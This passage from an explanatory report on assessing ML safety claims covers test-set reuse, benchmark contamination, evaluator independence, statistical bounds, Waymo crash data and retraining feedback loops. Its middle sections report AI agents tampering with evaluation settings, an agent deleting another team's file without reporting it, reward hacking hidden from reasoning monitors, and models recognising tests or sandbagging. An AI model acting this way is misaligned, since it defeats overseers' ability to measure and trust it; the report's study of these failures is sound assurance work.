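*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related method, the reusable holdout, which also puts software between the analyst and the data. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can use the held-out data only to check conclusions, through an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals. Either method would fit the four-part design as a gate between the accuracy evaluator and the people who read its scores.

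### New test sets for old benchmarks

Repeated use of a test set has done less harm in practice than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They drew on the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, then tested a wide range of old and new models.

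Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error L_S and the new error L_S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here L_D and L_D′ are the errors a model would have on unlimited data of the old and new kinds. The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is a real difference between the two kinds of data, and the third is chance. The new test sets were large enough to rule out chance as the main cause.

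The newest models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. Adaptation should have had the opposite effect, because the designers of the newest models had seen the most scores on the old test set. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidates for a new ImageNet set, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

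Other comparisons gave similar results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes one for handwritten digits, using a set of "lost" digits that almost no one had tested on. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard.

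This is reassuring if the aim is to find the better model, but a safety case needs the miss rate itself. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, even though the researchers had tried hard to reproduce the original conditions. A railway that collects a second set of photographs should expect some change in the miss rate even if nobody has misused the first set.

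Reuse may also cause more trouble on the railway, because its test set is at most a tenth the size of CIFAR-10's and an automated search can try thousands of candidates without anyone keeping count. Kaggle's teams also had a reason not to chase the public score, since they knew a fresh test would decide the prize, but a developer who expects no second test lacks that reason.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

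Language models are exposed to another form of leakage because developers train them on large amounts of public text and code. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI assembled with expert reviewers in 2024, is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was at the time, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

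One reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem. Given a short extract from one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair exactly.

The other reason was faulty scoring. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs.

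These two problems make high scores hard to interpret. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Any large improvement on that score could be a sign that a model had memorized more of the answers.

The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its own tests, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, block network access and delete each project's later history, which contains the human solution. These precautions stop a model from looking up answers during the test, but they can't remove answers it learned in training. The only reliable remedy is new tasks, so OpenAI recommends privately written ones despite their cost.

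### Keeping the evaluator's software separate

Even with good data, the evaluator may share too much with the learning software. *Designing Machine Learning Toolboxes* (Király, Löning and colleagues, 2021) sets out design rules for the software libraries that developers use to build models. It warns against the "learning strategy that scrutinizes itself", in which the code that learns also checks how well the learning went, because this makes it easier to reason in a circle when certifying that a model is reliable.

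Király and colleagues would keep scoring that tunes a model in the learning software but move scoring that judges the finished model to a separate workflow. Under this rule, the single accuracy evaluator in *AutonoML*, which serves both purposes, should become two. They also note that a performance check needs only the model's predictions and does not have to interact with the learner. This supports the earlier suggestion that the railway compare verdicts with labels in separate software.

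Suppose instead that training and evaluation share a routine that loads photographs and silently skips any it cannot crop. It skips 60 blurred photographs out of the 1,000, including 30 whose cracks the classifier would have missed. The evaluator then reports 20 misses out of 940, or 2.1%, when the true miss rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If another engineer had written the evaluator from the specification, it would probably have detected that 60 verdicts were missing.

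Király and colleagues distinguish a bad design from the methodological mistake it encourages. A disciplined team can get a fair score from a badly designed program, and keeping the evaluator separate does not stop a careless team from misusing it. They base their rule on argument and on experience of building such libraries, and give no measurements of how many errors it prevents.

### A test that became a training signal

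An evaluator that starts out independent can also lose its independence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a good score without doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

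*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety documentation. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged progress only by the model's words would have seen a 61% improvement even though the model was getting worse.

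In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. The evidence is still limited because the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and because the researchers inferred shortcuts from features of the solutions.

In the four-part decomposition, a testing-driven signal had become a learning-driven one. The reasoning was useful evidence as long as nothing rewarded the model for how the reasoning read. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning, the parameter controller could reduce it by changing the model's wording as well as its behaviour. This required no change to the evaluator, so an assessor could not have found it by testing the evaluator alone and would have had to check where the scores went.

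### Who runs the evaluator

Safety engineering has fairly clear rules about organisational independence. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three aspects. Technical independence means the checkers did not develop the system. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test and how, and can report results without the developer's approval. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires more independence for more critical functions. An independent person may be enough to assess a minor function, while the most critical ones need an independent organisation.

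Under these rules, a colleague of the rail developer would have only technical independence if the colleague had written none of the code. If the colleague's manager had promised the railway a delivery date, the manager might respond to a bad score by asking for another test with more favorable photographs.

Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, meet these conditions to varying degrees. Some, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have their own staff and funding. But an evaluator that wants to test a model before release needs access from the developer, which can set terms. When the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Under IEEE 1012, an evaluator subject to such approval would not have full managerial independence.

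Developers also control much of what the public learns. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release, including through internal evaluations, but readers had no results to check. Google has since become more open, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

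An evaluator can avoid these conditions by testing released models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of models from several developers, which includes a test of reward hacking in AI agents. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers would be unlikely to voluntarily publish a figure like the second about their own models, which is a good argument for outside testing.

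But testing from outside makes leakage harder to rule out, because only the developer can search the training data. OpenAI had to look for leakage in its rivals' models by questioning the models, which can reveal a remembered answer but can't prove there is none. Public comparisons also give developers a reason to tune their models for the test. An assessor for a critical system would need independence from the developer and access to the developer's data, and that access usually requires a contract or a law.

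### Models that can influence their own tests

The rail classifier can't influence its evaluator. It returns "cracked" or "sound" for each photograph and can't detect whether a photograph belongs to a test. An AI agent, however, may have access to the files, programs and networks around it, including those that produce its score.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings on the company's own research computers. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as one form of reward hacking. In one less direct scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An evaluator that measured only free space would have scored this as a complete success.

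A model can also affect its score without touching the evaluator, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured this ability by asking models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, which is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. More recent models may be better at recognising tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

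Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but it could make a good score almost worthless. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 10% of real tasks and in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise without moving it closer to 10%. The bias can also run the other way, because a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly on it. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon discusses this possibility alongside its chemical and biological tests.

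Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but the model may have some control over that reasoning too. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. A better check is to compare test results with records of real use. If the agent breaks the rule in 2.8% of tests and 10% of a random sample of real tasks, the tests understate how often it breaks the rule, whatever the reason.

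### Models that grade other models

Many tasks have no simple right answer, so developers often use one language model to grade another. Even a grader from a different company may be a poor independent check, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The best available grader may therefore share more of a strong model's errors than a weaker grader would.

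The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the railway can't afford human labels and uses a second image model to decide which rails are cracked. Each model misses 50 of 1,000 real cracks. The evaluator counts a miss only when the second model finds a crack in a rail that the classifier called sound.

| Cracks that both models miss | Misses the evaluator sees | Cracks the second model finds | Reported miss rate |
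|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 on average (independent errors) | 47.5 | 950 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 950 | 2.1% |
| 50 (identical errors) | 0 | 950 | 0% |

The second model is equally accurate in every row. If the developer reports only that the grader is 95% accurate, an assessor can't tell which row applies. Adding graders helps only if their errors differ. Three graders that are each wrong 5% of the time give a wrong majority verdict in about 0.7% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% of cases if they all make the same mistakes.

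To find out, the railway needs a random sample of rails with labels from a different kind of source, such as ultrasonic inspection. The sample must include rails that both models classified as sound, because any defects that both missed are in those rails.

### When a score still counts as evidence

Complete independence is rarely possible, because somebody who knows the task has to choose the test and the developer usually has to supply something. A score can still support a safety case if the developer can show an assessor that certain conditions hold. For the rail classifier, the developer might present the following evidence.

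| Condition | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The test cracks are new to the model | The place and date of every photograph, including those used to train any network the developer started from |
| The developer chose the model before seeing its test score, or the claim allows for the number of candidates | A log of every use of the test images |
| The evaluator accounts for every photograph and sends nothing back to the parameter controller | Its source code, its results on models with known faults, and a record of where each score went |
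| The labels do not share the model's errors | Ultrasonic or human checks on a random sample, including rails that the model called sound |
| The evaluator can report a bad result | The terms of its contract with the developer |
| The model cannot recognise the test or reach the scorer | For this classifier, a description of its inputs and outputs |

The last condition is easy to meet for the classifier and very hard to meet for a capable agent. Running the scorer on a separate machine can keep an agent from accessing its own scores, but nobody has a comparable way to guarantee that it won't recognise a test. A good test score is therefore much weaker evidence about an agent than about a classifier, unless records of real use confirm it. A bad score is usually worth taking seriously for both, because few of these biases make a model look more dangerous than it is.

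## Does measured accuracy support a safety claim?

Even an independent evaluator may measure something that has little to do with safety. The committee drafting ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation standard for frozen models, takes what it calls a performance-based approach. In their 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The requirements that guide performance come from the system level, so this doesn't mean that any high score is safe.

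Critics reply that a system's average accuracy can meet its threshold even if the system still fails in ways that injure people. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a cautious assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that don't separate misses from false alarms. The dispute is therefore mostly about which errors a score counts and how much testing supports it.

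### Misses and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose one frame in 1,000 from the inspection train shows a crack, and the rail classifier misses 5% of cracks and raises a false alarm on 1% of frames without cracks. The table compares the classifier, over 100,000 frames, with a program that never raises an alarm.

| | Cracks missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
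| Rail classifier | 5 of 100 | 999 | 99.0% |
| Program that never raises an alarm | 100 of 100 | 0 | 99.9% |

At a threshold of 99.5%, the useless program would pass and the useful one would fail. Salako and Muhammad note that AUC can also mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. AUC compares cracked frames with sound ones in pairs, so its value doesn't depend on how rare cracks are. The classifier could therefore have a high AUC even though only about 9% of its alerts are real.

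One fix is to weight errors by severity. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the classifier's total is 5 × 1,000 + 999 = 5,999, and the silent program's is 100,000. The ranking is now right, but it depends on the weight. If a miss counted as much as ten false alarms, the silent program would rank first again. The right weight depends on the rest of the railway, so the evaluator can't compute it.

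A weighted total also lets a drop in one kind of error offset a rise in another. A new version that removed all 999 false alarms but missed one more crack would score 6,000, almost the same as before. The railway would do better to set a separate limit on missed cracks and use the weights only to compare models that meet it.

Severity can also depend on the pattern of failures. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of air traffic control, where a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones. A score based on total downtime would not capture this difference.

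### Results by condition and calibrated probabilities

Another fix is to report results separately for each group or operating condition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets. The overall figure does not show that the cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin.

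Smaller groups give less certain results. If 40 of the 1,000 cracked-rail images come from wet tunnels and the classifier misses four of them, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. Checking many groups can also show differences that aren't real. If the classifier is equally good in 20 conditions, the chance that at least one looks significantly worse at the 5% level is about 64%. Engineers also can only report results for conditions that somebody recorded.

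A third repair uses the model's probabilities. If these are calibrated, a railway can send doubtful frames to a person and accept the rest. But calibration alone does not make a model useful. If one frame in 1,000 shows a crack, a program that gives every frame a 0.1% chance of showing one is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish frames with cracks from frames without them.

Calibration can also hold on average and fail in each condition. Suppose the classifier gives each of 1,000 frames a 10% crack probability, and 100 of them show cracks. If 20 of the 500 dry frames and 80 of the 500 wet frames show cracks, the true rates are 4% and 16%. The railway would underestimate the danger on wet track, so it also needs to check calibration in each condition, which raises the same problem of small samples.

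### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the developer improves the classifier and tests it on n new images of cracked rails, and it misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier misses nothing in a test of 3,000 images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 0.1%. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of images, so the developer would need about 4,700 images to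 make the same claim.

The test also often fails good models. A classifier that misses one crack in 5,000, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 images without a miss. The 5% guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps trying new models on the same images until one passes.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 images show only 300 cracks, photographed ten times each, and the classifier tends to find or miss all ten together, the test provides about as much evidence as 300 independent images, and the bound is 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines doubt about independence and finds, surprisingly, that for autonomous vehicles a record that includes some failures can allow confidence to grow towards certainty. One possible reason is that a few scattered failures suggest the tests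 don't merely repeat one another, which a perfect record can't rule out.

The bound also assumes that the labels are correct, that the model stays the same, and that the test images come from the conditions in service. The last assumption fails when those conditions drift. If 1% of cracks in service appear in conditions the test did not cover, the railway has to count them all as possible misses, as it did with poor photographs in the contract example. The bound after 3,000 tests without a miss then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and testing more images of the old conditions would hardly reduce it.

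### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They argue that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing under the zero-failure bound, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

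They reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which test results update an observer's earlier beliefs. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for a further time t, after running for t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours before it had an even chance of surviving a billion more.

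Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testing would take to produce one failure. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability and pointed out that a changing one would require more testing still.

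Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to this standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would still need over a million years.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and about 6,400 units of total running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, total running time had grown almost twelvefold, but this estimate had not quite quadrupled.

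Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are right. A railway could replay millions of images in a day, but it would still need a correct label for each. They also said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied having set a universal one such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, figures that other writers had attributed to them.

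### 271 million driverless miles

For driving, we can compare the testing that theory requires with the testing a company has done. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States, or safer. All the figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last column also give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

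| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column comes from solving the zero-failure bound for distance. Dividing 3 by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to complete the shortest fatality test and about 500 years to complete the longest. They concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

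Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, and reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. There were about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Chance matters with so few crashes, but if the benchmark is right, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still a reduction of about 85%.

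That is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver in these places. Waymo could show this with far less driving than the last column might suggest, because an 80% improvement is much easier to detect than a 20% one.

The mileage is too low to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. An equally dangerous fleet would cause none about 5% of the time and at most one about 20% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. It instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.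 This evidence is relevant, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is and covers only crashes that human drivers had.

The results also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48% and made up nearly half of Waymo's total. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, a difference too small to be significant.

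The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides little evidence about motorways or winter roads. Analysts have also noted that the cars keep to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo pools results from all its software releases, because dividing the data by release would weaken the statistics. At the human rate, a new release would have about one serious crash in 5 million miles, so going that far without one would show little about the release's safety.

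All this evidence came after deployment, whereas Kalra and Paddock had asked what developers could show beforehand. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later checks that decision against the crash data.

### An assurance case with numbers

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to combine test results with evidence about operation in an assurance case, the general form of a safety case. Its example is a component that detects stop signs. A safety failure occurs only if the component misses a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. After a warning, the car can slow down or use another method. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence.

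With testing alone, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. That is stricter than the 200 misses that 0.2% might suggest, because the developer has to allow for luck. The full calculation is

failure probability ≤ T × (1 − S − D) + S × (1 − G).

T is the upper limit that testing places on the miss rate, S is the share of use outside the intended scope, D is the share of misses that the component flags, and G is the share of out-of-scope use that the system detects. Kläs and colleagues assume the component fails on every sign outside its scope. The table shows the highest T that would meet the target as each piece of evidence is added.

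| Evidence in the argument | Highest T | Highest T if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Add 0.05% of use outside the intended scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Add warnings on at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Add a GPS check that detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In a sample, the component flagged 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. The 30% figure is the lower limit on that rate with 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label could hide a miss, so wrong labels reduce the number of misses permitted. With testing alone, that number falls from 149 to 64, so a developer might gain more by correcting labels than by improving the model.

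With this method, anyone who doubts the conclusion can point to the specific number they doubt. The weakest number is usually S, which Kläs and colleagues say developers can rarely derive from statistics alone. If the experts' estimate should have been 0.2% instead of 0.05%, out-of-scope use would take up the whole target before the GPS check, and no test score could make up for it.

Kläs and colleagues recommend software that recognises unfamiliar inputs, but they would leave its benefit out of the calculation because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope. The calculation can include the benefit of the GPS check because the developer can estimate how often cars leave Germany, the country in the example. All the figures are illustrative, and they had not yet applied the method to a real system.

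### What evidence from development can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many sets of detailed beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the system. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p is at least

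θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the railway wants 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.1%, and the developer aimed for 0.01%. If the assessor is 90% confident that the developer succeeded, about 830 clean images are enough. If the assessor is only 50% confident, the railway needs about 3,270, slightly more than the simple bound requires. Development evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if it is strong.

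This turns good development records into a stronger numerical claim, the step missing from EASA's objectives. But the 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers a development method that has succeeded on all n previous projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give about 92%. However, the projects must be truly similar, and somebody must have established that each product met its goal. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers who relied on the IEC 61508 standard still did not agree on what reliability its recommended practices justified.

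One failure can undo much of this confidence, and its effect depends on how much detail the records contain. In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, an assessor who knows only that an error occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further tests without failure. An equally cautious assessor who knows that the error was a miss may never regain it. The assessor's earlier beliefs allow for a good classifier whose rare errors are nearly all false alarms, so a miss is strong evidence that this classifier is bad. The less detailed record therefore supports a more optimistic claim about the same events. Confidence can recover after a miss if the assessor has grounds to assume that even a good classifier will sometimes make each kind of error.

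Even with strong prior evidence, the most demanding claims are impractical to support by testing. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the system's failure rate was ten times lower than the limit would still need to see about 830 million hours of operation without a failure, which would take one machine about 95,000 years.

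## Can training and deployment be kept apart?

The bounds in the last section assume that the model in service is the tested one. Developers ensure this by keeping training and deployment apart. In *AutonoML*, the inflow data controller can send "instructional data", including data for later adaptation, to the parameter controller. The separation holds as long as data collected in service goes to the parameter controller only when a person decides to send it.

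This gives an assessor a fixed object to test. Let Θ be the set of all parameter values that the model could have in service. The safety case has to show that

for every θ in Θ, the model M_θ meets its requirements.

For a frozen model, Θ has one member. Separating training from deployment also leaves a record of which data shaped the model. If the rail classifier misses a crack in a tunnel, engineers can count the tunnel photographs in its training set and know that it has not learned from any others since.

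Even a frozen model can differ from the one that was tested. A team in Scotland worked inside a secure environment to develop a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions, and the trained model could not be taken out because it might reveal patients' data. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, engineers had to retrain it outside and could not reproduce the original training exactly. They sensibly compared the new model's accuracy and calibration with the original results.

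### Retraining on data from service

The mildest breach is periodic retraining. The railway might collect photographs for a year, train a new classifier on them, test it and install it. Each version is fixed while in service, but its training data depend on the previous version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose new data cover only the loans its lending model approved.

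Suppose that 40% of the faint marks of a certain type on the railway are cracks. The classifier correctly gives these marks a 40% crack probability. Crews are short of time and visit only 40% of them, finding a crack at 40% of those they visit. If the railway's database lists every unvisited rail as sound, only 16% of the marks are labelled "cracked". The next classifier learns to give them a 16% probability, crews visit 16%, and the following training set labels 6.4% as cracked.

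Random inspections slow this decline. If the railway inspects a random share a of the marks whatever the classifier's verdict, and q is the real share of cracks, the probability p changes with each retraining as follows:

p_new = a·q + (1 − a)·q·p_old.

| Marks inspected at random | At the start | After one retraining | After two | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 0% |
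| 10% | 40% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% | 25.6% | 25% |

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses rules of this form, where the average label is a stable signal, which the model can't affect, plus β times the model's prediction. Retraining settles if β is between −1 and 1, and the final prediction is the stable signal divided by 1 − β. With 10% random inspection, the signal is 0.04 and β is 0.36, which gives 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%. Hardt also proves that adding a penalty of weight δ on large predictions extends the range to |β| < 1 + δ, so retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences its own data.

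However, it can settle on a wrong answer. At 6.25%, the classifier's prediction equals the share of marks labelled "cracked", so an accuracy evaluator that used these labels would report perfect calibration. For obvious marks that are cracks 99% of the time, the same rule settles at about 91%, so the classifier still finds the easy cracks but stops finding the difficult ones.

Hardt shows how to recover the signal from three successive models. In the second row of the table, the prediction falls by 21.6 points and then by about 7.8. Dividing the second fall by the first gives β, which is 0.36. Subtracting 0.36 × 40% from 18.4% leaves 4%, and dividing that by the 10% inspection share gives the true figure of 40%. This method works only if nothing else changes between the rounds.

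The railway could fix this more simply by recording unvisited rails as "not inspected" and leaving them out of the training set. The labels for the faint marks would then average 40% again. As with monitoring, though, crews would still have to visit some marks that the classifier predicts are harmless.

A related problem arises when a model labels new training data itself. Suppose it labels marks that each have a 40% chance of being a crack. If it calls them all "sound", the share of cracks in the labels falls to zero, whereas calling 40% of them "cracked" preserves the share. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports experiments in image classification and language modelling that fit this reasoning, in which models that behaved more like random samplers were often better calibrated and more stable under feedback. It also shows that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its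 biases.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

In medicine, the response to a prediction can change the outcome itself, whereas a crew's visit doesn't change whether the rail was cracked in the photograph. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, so fewer of them deteriorate, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

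Suppose the model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If all 100 are treated, only about 30 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records would predict a 30% risk for similar patients. Doctors might then leave them untreated, in which case about 60 of the next 100 would deteriorate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates on such data may remove useful signals in this way.

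A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts a high chance of death, which leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that cause harm in this way while their measured performance stays good. It also finds that a model may be helping if it becomes worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients. A system that retrains whenever measured performance drops could therefore replace a useful model and keep a harmful one.

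To avoid this, the people monitoring the model need to know who received treatment and why. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* sets out cases of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model and gives the treatment only to some of the patients with an alert. In the hardest, standards of care change at the same time and patients without an alert also start to receive the treatment. A score that compares predictions with outcomes can't separate these effects.

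### Controllers that adapt in flight

Yearly retraining at least produces versions that engineers can test. An adaptive flight controller changes its parameters during flight, and engineers have had experience with such controllers since the 1950s.

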